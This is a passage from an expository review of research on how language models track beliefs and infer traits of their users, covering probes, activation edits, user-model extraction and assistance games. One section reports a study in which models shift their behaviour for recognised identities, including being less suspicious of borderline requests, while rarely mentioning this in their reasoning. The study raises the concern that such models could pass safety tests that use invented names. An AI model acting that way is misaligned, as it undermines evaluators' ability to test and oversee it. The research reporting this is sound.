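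Sohail and colleagues gave the models a written record of the last ten rounds and set no time limit. People had to remember the rounds and choose within three or four seconds. GPT-5's advantage could therefore come partly from better access to the evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that giving people the same record would strengthen the comparison.

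## What happens inside a language model when it tracks someone's beliefs?

In very short stories, some language models label each character and object, record which ones belong together, and look up that record when asked what a character believes. Researchers have traced this process in open models, whose developers publish the network so that anyone can examine and change its activations. This evidence can distinguish between methods that produce the same answer, which test scores often can't. It doesn't show whether a model that tracks beliefs also understands how they lead people to act.

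### Two kinds of evidence

Researchers use probes to test whether information is present in a model's activations, and interventions to test whether the model uses it. Suppose a probe can predict from the activations whether Sally believes the marble is in the basket. The model may be representing her belief, or the probe may only be detecting the words "leaves the room" in the story. In either case, the model might not use the information when it answers. Researchers can check this by changing the activations. If the answer then changes from "the basket" to "the box", those activations affect the model's answer. Sofroniew and colleagues intervened in this way when they steered Claude with emotion vectors.

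A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each one. Every layer of the network updates these lists. Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

### Editing a belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs in Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees this happen in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and recorded the activations of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained one probe to detect whether the statement was true according to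 Noor and another to detect whether it was really true. A probe calculates

P(true) = σ(w · x + b)

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

Probes on many of the attention heads could detect what was really true. Most probes for the character's belief did no better than guessing, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time.

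The weights also show how to edit the activations, because moving *x* in the direction of *w* raises the probability that the probe calculates. Zhu and colleagues made such edits while Mistral answered two-option questions about characters' beliefs. They took one of the directions from a further probe, which they had trained to recognise statements that were true according to the character but false in fact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the percentage of stories for which Mistral was right about both versions:

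| Edit | Character is right | Character is wrong | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "true for the character, false in fact" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

Without edits, Mistral tended to answer with the facts, so it did worse than guessing when the character was wrong. Random edits had almost no effect, so disturbing the heads is not enough to improve the answers. Pushing the activations towards the character's belief did not help either, although the probes could read that belief, which shows that being able to decode a belief does not prove that the model uses it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the facts may have outweighed the edit. The combined direction, which strengthens one signal and weakens the other, doubled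 the score for false beliefs.

The same edit worked less well on another small model, DeepSeek-7B. The model's score rose from 47 to 74 per cent when the character was wrong but fell from 73 to 63 per cent when the character was right. It answered both versions correctly 38 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent. The edit seems mainly to have pushed DeepSeek's answers away from the facts, whatever the character had seen.

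In Mistral, the combined direction responded most to the relevant words, those describing what the character wanted and did, what changed, and whether she saw the change. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applies the same method to models that process images as well as text. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports evidence that representations of belief are more reliable in larger models and in models further trained to follow instructions.

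### Looking back twice

Editing a representation can show that it matters without showing how the model arrives at an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole process in Llama-3-70B, an 80-layer model that Meta released in 2024. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob believes the bottle contains.

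The model first tags each character, object and content by order of appearance, so Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first content. Attention heads then copy the tags for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", which binds the three together. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their tags to the last token of the prompt and looks back for a matching pair. It finds the pair at "beer" but retrieves only the tag "first content", so it looks back again for the word with that tag.

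| Layers | Token | What the activations contain |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob" and "bottle" | The tags "first character" and "first object" |
| 33–38 | "beer" | Both of those tags and "first content" |
| 34–52 | Last token of the prompt | The tag "first content" |
| After 56 | Last token of the prompt | The word "beer" |

Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where an attendant puts a number on a coat, gives the owner a ticket with the same number, and later uses the ticket to find the coat. The method suits a system that reads a story before the question, because it can label everything and leave the search until the question arrives.

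To test this account, the researchers copied activations from one story into another. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model had answered correctly. Suppose the question about the restaurant is now what Carla believes the cup contains, so the answer is "coffee". In a second story, Carla fills her cup with tea before Bob fills his bottle, so the answer is "tea". When the researchers copied the last token's activations after layer 56 from the second story into the first, the model gave the second story's answer in all 80 pairs, as expected if those activations contain the word itself.

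When they copied activations from between layers 34 and 52, the model instead answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. It did so because the copied activations contained the tag "first content", which referred to tea in the second story but refers to beer in the first. Memorising how such stories usually continue would not, on its own, explain this answer.

Other swaps tested the binding step. The researchers exchanged the tags at the two drinks, so that "beer" had the tags of Carla's cup and "coffee" had those of Bob's bottle. The model then named the wrong drink, most consistently when they made the exchange between layers 33 and 38. Exchanging the tags at the characters and objects also changed the answer, but only when the researchers kept the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the new tags spread to the drinks and the question, so the tags still matched and the answer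 stayed the same.

### Adding what someone saw

In the restaurant story, Bob doesn't know what is in Carla's cup, so the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer becomes "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found that the model makes this change using a third lookback. The model creates a tag at the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use a copy of the tag to retrieve information from that sentence.

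The researchers again swapped activations, between a story in which one character could see the other and one in which that character could not. Swapping them at the sentence about visibility changed the answer when done in layers 10 to 23. Swapping them at the question changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap changed the answer alone, but both together did. A lookback in those layers would produce this result, because changing only one copy of the tag leaves it without a match. The researchers do not know exactly what the model retrieves. They suspect it is the tag of the character being watched, which would let Bob's beliefs include what Carla did.

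### How far the result extends

Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in two other 2024 models, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Of the 15 models they tested, only these two and the original one answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly both with and without the sentences about visibility. The experiments therefore explain how capable models of that period got simple questions right, but not why other models got them wrong. When the researchers added a third character, object and drink, all three models still did well if no character could see another, but none answered reliably when a character could see another.

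The stories also made the task easier than the Sally-Anne test. They came from four templates, and the prompt included the rule that characters form beliefs only by performing or observing an action. Each character in the restaurant has either a true belief or no belief. The researchers also ran some of their experiments on the stories that Zhu and colleagues used, which include false beliefs. They found similar steps in similar layers, but the model represented the tags in different parts of its activations. They call this evidence preliminary.

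*Mechanist* (2026) presents an AI system that investigates how neural networks work. In Pythia-1B, a very small open model, the system found one attention head that matters for beliefs attributed to others and three that matter for personal beliefs, and confirmed their roles by disabling them. The effect of disabling these heads changed along with the model's abilities during training, which suggests that the heads and the abilities developed together.

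*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) examines nested beliefs in two larger models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, and separates questions that a model could answer with a shortcut from those it could not. For example, if Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, and Anne knows this, a model could work out what Anne thinks Sally thinks by considering only Sally's belief. An experiment on such a question might reveal only how the model tracks first-order beliefs.

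### Training a model to use what it represents

If a model represents what people want and believe, strengthening those representations might help it act on them. Li, Shi and Deng (2026) tried this in *CoSToM* with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models from 2024. In one of their examples, a model correctly infers that the other person in a negotiation wants firewood, then offers water.

The researchers first looked for the layers that contain this information, using two copies of the same model. One copy processed a negotiation over food, water and firewood. The researchers inserted its activations from a chosen layer into the other copy, which they used to identify what each negotiator wanted, believed and intended. In Llama, the second copy identified the first negotiator's desires 41 per cent of the time with activations from layer 2 and 5 per cent of the time with activations from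 layer 20.

Li and colleagues conclude that early layers contain most of the information about mental states, but the score was already 37 per cent at layer 0, where the activations represent little more than the words themselves. The second copy may therefore have inferred the desires from the words instead of decoding an inference already made by the first. This would also help explain why Zhu and colleagues found that the attention heads most informative about characters' beliefs were in the middle layers.

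The next step was to train small additions to the early layers of the first copy, called adapters, while leaving the second copy unchanged. Training minimised

L = -log P(y | h, q)

where *h* is the inserted activations, *q* is a question about someone's mental state, and P is the probability that the second copy gives to the correct answer *y*. Li and colleagues call this steering, but it changes the model permanently, whereas Zhu and colleagues edited activations only while the model was answering. After training, the second copy could identify the first negotiator's desires from layer 24 of Llama 51 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent.

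Finally, they told the second copy to write the next line of the negotiation. Three graduate students rated replies to 100 dialogues on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison includes a version with adapters throughout the second copy as well, trained on the same data:

| Model | Understanding of the other person | Coherence | Negotiation strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.165 | 0.430 | 0.460 |
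| Llama, adapters throughout | 0.310 | 0.535 | 0.560 |
| Llama, CoSToM | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.595 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.140 | 0.445 | 0.450 |
| Qwen, adapters throughout | 0.235 | 0.505 | 0.515 |
| Qwen, CoSToM | 0.565 | 0.710 | 0.680 |

The largest gains were in understanding, but those scores depend on wording as well as accuracy. A reply could earn full marks only by using explicit phrases such as "You believe that…", and a reply with no psychological language scored zero, even if the negotiator understood the other side perfectly and simply offered the firewood. The strategy ratings are more relevant to performance, and on those CoSToM had only a small advantage over the broader training for Llama. When GPT-5.1 judged the Llama replies instead, the broader training scored slightly higher on strategy (0.576 compared with 0.571). All these scores are for single replies, so they do not show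 whether the models would have reached better agreements. The results suggest that training on mental states can improve dialogue, but they reveal less than the swapping experiments do about how a model works without that training.

### A test of consistency

Muchovej and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's answers met their standard of a coherent, abstract and consistent causal model of other minds. They did not examine GPT-4o's activations.

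In the fruit task, Jason chooses between a nearby box and a basket fifty steps away. The researchers tested GPT-4o on all 243 combinations of what he likes, what he believes is in each container and what is really there. They compared its predictions with those of a full rule-based model that stands in for human judgement, and with those of simpler models that ignore his beliefs, his desires or the effort of walking. GPT-4o agreed most closely with the full model. It usually predicted the nearby box, which is right 85 per cent of the time, but this doesn't fully explain the agreement, because a model that always predicted the box matched GPT-4o less well than the full model did.

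In the equivalent film task, where the choice is between starting times of 5 and 90 minutes, GPT-4o still agreed most with the full model, but much less closely. For each kind of answer, the researchers also measured how well GPT-4o's responses about fruit predicted its responses about films, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the tasks |
|---|---|
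| Beliefs | 0.78 |
| Actions | 0.48 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |
| Desires | 0.18 |

The tasks may be less alike than their logic suggests, because waiting another 85 minutes is a greater nuisance than walking fifty steps. The researchers did not test whether people would treat the two choices the same way.

That objection does not apply to their last test, which compared answers within each task. Suppose a system learns that Jason walked to the basket, and infers that he likes only apples and believes the box contains oranges. If the researchers then give it that desire and belief, it should predict that he walks to the basket. The system could be wrong about Jason and still pass, because the test requires only that its answers be consistent with each other. GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect consistency that a causal model would produce. It also failed a stricter test, which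 used Bayes' rule to calculate the inferences that would follow from its own predictions.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no theory of mind, and expect other language models to perform similarly. They tested only the May 2024 version, so later models might be more consistent.

### Is tracking beliefs enough?

Prakash and colleagues did not study GPT-4o, so their results do not show that any one model has the lookback mechanism but lacks consistency. Such a model could exist, though, and researchers would disagree about whether it had a theory of mind.

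The argument in favour is that the mechanism is systematic. It works for different names, containers and drinks, it takes account of who can see whom, and it correctly predicted the surprising answer "beer". Butterfill and Apperly argue that a creature can track beliefs in a limited way without a full theory of them, and a model with lookbacks could do the same. Inconsistency might then be a failure to apply an ability, which also happens to people. GPT-4o's results offer some support for this view, because its inferences about beliefs correlated far more strongly between tasks than its inferences about desires.

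However, nothing in the mechanism seems specific to minds. If one camera photographs a bottle of beer and another photographs a cup of coffee, the same kind of tags could help a model answer questions about what each photograph shows, just as a child can pass the false-photograph task without thinking about beliefs. A record of what Bob believes is in the bottle is also not enough to predict whether he will drink from it, because that depends on what he wants. The lookback experiments did not test predictions of behaviour.

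The second argument is stronger if theory of mind means both attributing mental states and using them to predict or explain behaviour. Lookbacks explain how a model can attribute mental states. There is some evidence linking this to predicting behaviour. Zhu and colleagues found a direction using questions about beliefs, then applied it while Mistral predicted what characters would do. Mistral's accuracy when the character was mistaken rose from 30 to 40 per cent, and the share of stories for which it got both versions right rose from 26 to 33 per cent. Its predictions of behaviour therefore depend at least partly on activations that also affect its answers about beliefs.

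The same direction gave mixed results when the models had to infer beliefs from actions. Mistral's accuracy rose from 22 to 38 per cent when the character was mistaken, but fell from 91 to 73 per cent when the character was right. The share of stories for which it got both versions right rose from 16 to 22 per cent, while DeepSeek's share fell from 29 to 28 per cent. A more direct test would change a model's representation of a character's belief, then check whether its predictions of what he will do and its explanations of what he has done both change to match.

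## What do AI assistants infer about the people they talk to?

AI assistants infer traits such as gender, age, education and nationality from what users write, and these inferences can change the answers users get. In the experiments on belief tracking, researchers knew the right answers because they had decided what each character believed. But real users rarely describe themselves, and an assistant may never get feedback on whether its inferences are correct. Researchers use the term "user model" for what a system represents about the person it is talking to, whether or not the system states it.

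An inference about a user raises three separate questions: whether it is accurate, whether it rests on a stereotype, and whether the user can see it. If 80 per cent of the people who ask an assistant about knitting are women, an assistant that treats everyone who asks as a woman will usually be right. But it relies on a stereotype every time, and a man who gets only dress patterns may never learn why.

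### Private facts in ordinary text

In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues reported that language models could infer private attributes from ordinary text. For example, a woman who never states her age or where she lives may unintentionally reveal both by complaining about a particular tram line and mentioning which film came out in her last year at school. A program can draw the same conclusions a detective could, but for thousands of people at once.

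*Language Models Model Us* points out that these inferences threaten privacy whether the model misuses the information or somebody else uses the model to get it. Users might not want a system to routinely infer their gender, ethnicity or personal beliefs. The same inferences could also help a system manipulate them.

More recent research has mostly examined the inferences a chatbot makes during a conversation, when nobody has asked it to guess anything.

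### A dashboard for the user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for these inferences in the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot Meta released in 2023. They trained probes to read the model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and built a dashboard that shows and updates these estimates during the conversation. Users can also change an estimate, and the system then steers the chatbot's activations towards the new value. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, the same team reports finding such user models in several open chatbots.

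Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six turns of conversation, its estimates were right 78 per cent of the time. Over all turns, they were right 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women. With so few participants, a handful of people could account for much of that difference. Participants liked being able to see the estimates. The dashboard helped them notice biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control.

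Like the probes for characters' beliefs, these probes may detect only particular words. In a talk on this research, Viégas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, gave the example of a user whom the probe classifies as wealthy when he writes that he owns a Rolls-Royce. A useful test could use a message from a chauffeur who mentions her employer's Rolls-Royce. A probe that responds only to the words would classify her as wealthy too.

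### What a model assumes and what is true

A probe can also mislead if researchers train it to predict users' real attributes rather than what the model infers about them. If a model mistakes a woman for a man and recommends men's clothes, a probe that correctly outputs "woman" does not describe the inference behind the recommendation. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, an AI research organisation, therefore distinguish a user's real attributes from the model's "revealed belief", which is what the model assumes about the user in its answers.

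To find a revealed belief, the researchers add a question whose answer depends on the attribute. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model directs her to an office in Tokyo, the answer reveals an assumption that she lives in Japan. Another language model estimates which attribute each of several such answers assumes, and the researchers average its estimates.

They then trained decoders for two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each decoder is a copy of the model it examines, further trained to answer questions about that model's activations, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The training examples covered up to 80 attributes. In each example, an instruction hidden from the user said something about them, such as that they exercise a few times a month. The user then asked a question for which this mattered, such as how many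 calories to eat. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it could not copy the description from the instruction.

The researchers tested the smaller model's decoder on real conversations with people who had reported their own gender. They used conversations in which the model assumed the same gender when it wrote a short biography of the user and when it wrote the user's obituary. The decoder was meant to detect the gender the model assumed, and it did so 73 per cent of the time. It matched the user's reported gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the researchers asked the model directly.

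These figures also suggest the model was not very good at inferring gender from ordinary conversation. The larger model's decoder matched the user's real gender only 47 per cent of the time. When asked directly, that model was correct even less often, at 26 per cent for an open question and 6 per cent for multiple choice. The 6 per cent figure is far below chance, so the model was probably avoiding the question. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

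The decoder also detected changes that the researchers made inside the smaller model, although they had not trained it on such changes. In one test, a user says she can't start her day without kimchi stew, which suggests that she is Korean. As the researchers strengthened 14 of the model's units that they had linked to France, the model became more likely to write "France" in the user's biography, and the decoder's answers changed in a similar way.

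Choi and colleagues give the example of an assistant that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces her unfounded fears. The example illustrates why a hidden user model could be dangerous even when it is accurate, but it is not one of their experimental results. Most of their tests concerned less sensitive judgements, such as the user's country, occupation or religion.

### A user in 128 numbers

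In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted a user model by training a short list of numbers to reproduce what a language model infers about a user. They studied three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B) and 13 user attributes, including income, political orientation, emotional state and trust in AI.

Researchers first give the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user. Because models tend to favour options in particular positions, they repeat each question with the options in different orders and average the probabilities the model gives each answer. After a conversation about an overdraft, for example, a model might give "low income" a probability of 70 per cent, "middle" 25 per cent and "high" 5 per cent. These probabilities are the target for training, whether or not they are right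 about the user.

The method then uses two copies of the model. The first, called the teacher, reads the conversation. The second, the student, receives only the question about the user's income. The researchers compress the teacher's activations *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers, into a user vector *v* of 128 numbers, and add a version of this vector to the student's activations *s*:

v = A × h

s′ = s + B × v

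Here A and B are grids of adjustable numbers, called matrices. A selects what to keep from the teacher's activations, and B determines how to write it into the student's. Training changes only A and B and leaves both copies of the model as they were. It minimises

L = Σ b(x) × log(b(x) / b̂(x))

where *x* runs over the possible answers, b(x) is the probability that the model gave to each answer after reading the conversation, and b̂(x) is the probability that the student gives. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The student never sees the conversation, so it can match the target only if the 128 numbers contain the relevant information.

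Probes could read the model's inferences from this vector almost as well as from the full activations, and the vector was better for changing them. In Llama, steering with it changed the model's answer about the user to the intended one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for steering based on the full activations and 13 per cent for random changes. In one example, changing the inferred income from middle to low made the model recommend cheaper travel. But the edits also changed 37 per cent of the model's answers about other attributes.

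#### Why stated attributes are a poor guide

Many earlier studies trained probes on conversations where the user states an attribute or gives an obvious clue to it. Holmov and colleagues tested this approach by adding such cues to the start of ordinary requests and training probes on the resulting activations. They compared those probes with ones trained on what the models inferred from natural conversations. The table gives the range of scores across the three models. Each score is an average over the possible values of an attribute, using F₁, the measure used earlier for lists of beliefs. A perfect score is 1.

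| Probe trained on | Tested on stated cues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural conversations, full activations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Natural conversations, user vector | 0.52–0.70 | 0.66–0.68 |

A probe trained on stated cues only has to recognise the cue, such as a user saying that she is a woman. In a natural conversation, the model has to combine weaker evidence, like the user's vocabulary and choice of topics, and Holmov and colleagues conclude that it may represent the result differently. Probes on the full activations also did well when the researchers trained them on natural conversations (second row of the table), so the choice of training conversations matters more than the compression.

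The comparison favours the new method because, for natural conversations, it treats the model's multiple-choice answers as correct, and only the new probes were trained on answers of that kind. The older probes' low scores therefore show that they disagree with the model's answers, which does not necessarily mean they are wrong about users. Chen and colleagues' dashboard also relied on artificial training conversations, yet its estimates were fairly accurate for the people who tried it.

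### Stereotypes and the default user

Holmov and colleagues averaged the user vectors to find what kind of user each model assumes by default. In all three models, this user was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign, but only "benign" had a high probability (0.98). The study also found that a model's refusals depend partly on the intent it infers.

The average depends on which conversations the researchers used, as they acknowledge, and it also seems to depend on how they measured it. Choi and colleagues found that when they asked the Llama 3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They also report that models often assume by default that a user is in the United States, whereas the default user Holmov and colleagues found is European. A model may therefore have no single picture of its typical user, and its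 assumptions may vary with the question it is asked.

Defaults matter most when a user reveals little about herself, but the model may interpret what she does reveal through stereotypes. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) found that models' representations of a user's gender, race and class affect the careers and activities the models recommend. Commercial models refused to answer when a user asked what career she could have "as a woman", but they still acted on traits they had inferred from context. A model's refusal to discuss gender is therefore weak evidence that gender doesn't affect its advice.

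Accuracy alone is not enough reason for a model to use an inference about a user. For example, a model that correctly infers that a user is a woman may have no good reason to recommend different careers to her. An inaccurate inference can be harmless if it never affects an answer.

### Recognising a particular person

Some assistants receive the user's identity directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives the model the email address of the user's account. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, tested whether recognising a person changes a model's behaviour on tasks that have nothing to do with who is asking. Their study, also from Transluce, used 280 identities in four equal groups:

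- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from other fields, such as actors and athletes
- invented members of the American public

Each identity appeared in an email address, a folder name and a file of facts about the user. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 what it would do in an ethical dilemma and how confident it was that it would actually do it. They also had it estimate its chance of solving difficult problems and respond to requests that might or might not be harmful. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded an assistant's answers out of 10. The tasks were the same for every identity, and the researchers compared each result with the average for members of the public.

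With well-known people in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. Its estimated chance of solving a hard problem was 1.5 percentage points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower. It also reasoned before answering more often in the trials about dilemmas, by 4 percentage points. Invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer explains part of the effect and the name adds to it. The celebrities barely changed Claude's confidence in how it would act.

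For a few people, the effects were much larger than these averages. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and the share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 points. It was also suspicious of her borderline requests 7.3 points less often than of the public's. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. On average, outright refusals were no rarer for well-known people in AI. The researchers stress that these results are not evidence about the people named, and believe that the behaviour is an unintended result of training.

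None of the users in the experiment was real, so the model was responding to identities it couldn't verify. In a separate test that gave the model each person's name and profession, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements for 61 to 71 per cent of the famous people, but it sometimes added that the user might only share the name.

Other models showed similar effects. Zhong and colleagues compared Askell's identity with ordinary ones on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for her in 22 of them, with a statistically significant difference in 16, and no model showed a significant change in the opposite direction. But in a full test of another model, GLM-5.2, she ranked 45th for the size of the effect, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ranked first. So it would be hard to predict from one model which people another will treat differently.

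#### What the written reasoning leaves out

Claude rarely mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning. Another language model checked the records and found a mention in 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84 per cent. The researchers could read only summaries of the Sonnet models' reasoning, so the full text may have contained more mentions. But confidence fell almost as much when they turned reasoning off, which suggests that much of the effect does not depend on written reasoning.

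In the comparison based on Askell, some older models mentioned the user's identity much more often, with GLM-4.6 doing so in 64 per cent of its reasoning records and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 per cent. The latest Claude and GPT models tested did so in less than 3 per cent, although Gemini 3.5 Flash, also a recent model, did so in 63 per cent. The shifts in behaviour did not decline in the same way, so reading a model's reasoning has become less useful for detecting them.

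The average effects are small, and Zhong and colleagues found no obvious harm. Their main concern is safety testing, which often uses made-up names and companies. A model that behaves differently for people it recognises might pass those tests without showing how it would treat a real person in a powerful position.

### Can users see what a model has inferred?

The simplest way to learn what an assistant has inferred about a user is to ask it, but Choi and colleagues' results show that its answer may differ from what it assumes in practice. In *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, steering a model's activations towards the user's correct age group made its stated guess more accurate, and steering them away made it less accurate. This shows that the activations influence the guess, but it doesn't prove that the model had already inferred the right age and withheld it,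 since the steering itself supplied information about the answer.

A dashboard avoids relying on the model's own account, but it can show only attributes that its designers chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that has no such list. One language model, the verbaliser V, turns activations *h* into a written description. A second, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training the two together minimises

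L = ‖h - R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstructed ones. A description that leaves out important information makes reconstruction harder, so the verbaliser has a reason to include whatever the activations represent. The resulting descriptions included traits of the user, such as gender and occupation, that a reader could infer from the conversation.

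In one case, the method uncovered a mistaken inference. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was "really" a Russian speaker, long before the model began to write in Russian. The user's mention of vodka does not seem to have caused this, because the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

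The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples that paired a message translated into English with a reply still in the original language. These would reward a model for looking for signs of a user's "real" language, even where there were none. The model's inference about the user was wrong mainly because of this training error, and a user who suddenly got a reply in Russian could not have known this.

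The descriptions can also be wrong, because the verbaliser often invents details, such as the name of a book that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its claims about general themes were more reliable than its claims about specific details, and that claims it repeated at several points in the text were more likely to be true. If it describes a user as a nurse at a particular hospital, it might therefore be right that she works in health care but wrong about the hospital. The researchers recommend using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses and checking those by other means, as they did with the training data.

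Methods that read activations require access to the model's internals. The developer of a commercial assistant has that access, but users normally do not, so they can see what the assistant has inferred about them only if the developer shows them.

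## Does modelling a person's goals make an AI system a better helper?

Modelling a person's goals can make an AI system a better helper when her instructions are vague and the system's model of her is accurate. Most of the evidence comes from games and simulated users. Trials with real people have either found smaller benefits or lacked a comparison group. The user models in the previous section mostly covered traits such as gender and nationality, whereas helping someone mainly requires knowing what she wants.

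### Assistance games

An assistance game is a formal model in which a machine helps a person whose goal it does not know. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The person and the machine act in the same environment. On each turn, both see the state *s*, choose actions aₕ and aₘ, and receive the same reward,

R(s, aₕ, aₘ; θ)

where θ represents what the person wants. She knows θ, while the machine starts with only a probability for each value that θ might have. Because the machine earns her reward, it does best by finding out what she wants and helping her get it.

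Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would not produce a helper. A robot that learned a woman's reward function and adopted it would seek coffee for itself in the morning instead of making hers. The method also assumes that she acts as if the robot were not there, so it doesn't account for her showing the robot where she keeps the spare coffee. In an assistance game, she has a reason to teach the robot because its mistakes lower her reward too.

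Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a woman and a robot who make paperclips and staples. She goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 - θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.51. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

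The paper also proves that all the machine needs to remember about the past to act optimally is its current probabilities for θ. This makes assistance games much easier to solve than most games with private information, though large ones are still hard. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster method that also relaxes the assumption that the person is rational.

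### When to ask

A machine that knows it might be wrong about a person's goal has a reason to ask. Suppose a household robot sees a woman put a suitcase on her bed. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she is about to leave and wants help packing, and a 30 per cent chance that she has just come home and wants her clothes washed. The right help is worth 10 to her. The wrong help costs her 8, because nobody wants to find her holiday clothes in the washing machine. A question costs 1, for the interruption. The expected values are:

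Acting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (-8) = 4.6

Asking: 10 - 1 = 9

If the robot's confidence in the likelier goal is *p*, acting beats asking only when

10p - 8(1 - p) > 9

which means that *p* must be above 17/18, or about 94 per cent. If she is on the phone and an interruption costs 3, the threshold falls to 83 per cent.

All this depends on the robot having an accurate model of her. Suppose it learned about suitcases from people who travel constantly, so it puts the chance that she is leaving at 97 per cent when it is really 70. It calculates that acting is worth 9.46 and does not ask, but its help is worth only 4.6 on average, about half as much as if it had asked. If the real chance is 30 per cent, its help is worth -2.6, so she would be better off without it. If the robot understands her answers correctly only 75 per cent of the time, asking is worth 4.5, slightly less than the 4.6 from acting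 on its first guess when the real chance is 70 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that watching her for longer may not reveal errors in the robot's model, because her behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and habits.

Systems in daily use make mistakes about people. In the proceedings edited by Alon and colleagues, Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe SAMI, an agent that introduces students on an online master's course to classmates with similar interests. It has served more than 11,000 users, who frequently asked it to revise what it had recorded about them. For example, if a student wrote that she was born in Seoul but was a researcher in Atlanta, SAMI might list Seoul as her home and recommend classmates there. Kim, Islam and Goel designed a version that uses the student's correction to find the step that went wrong, fixes the record and explains the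 change to her.

### Predicting a partner's moves

Even when a person's goal is obvious, a helper may need to predict how she will pursue it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it, and both earn the same points.

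The researchers trained some agents only with other agents, either copies of themselves or members of a varied population. They trained another agent with a neural network that had learned to imitate human players from recordings of people playing together, about 16 games for each of five kitchens. In the first tests, a second network, trained on different games from the same recordings, stood in for a person. The agents that had never encountered human play scored very well with each other but far worse with this stand-in. The agent trained with the imitation network did much better with it.

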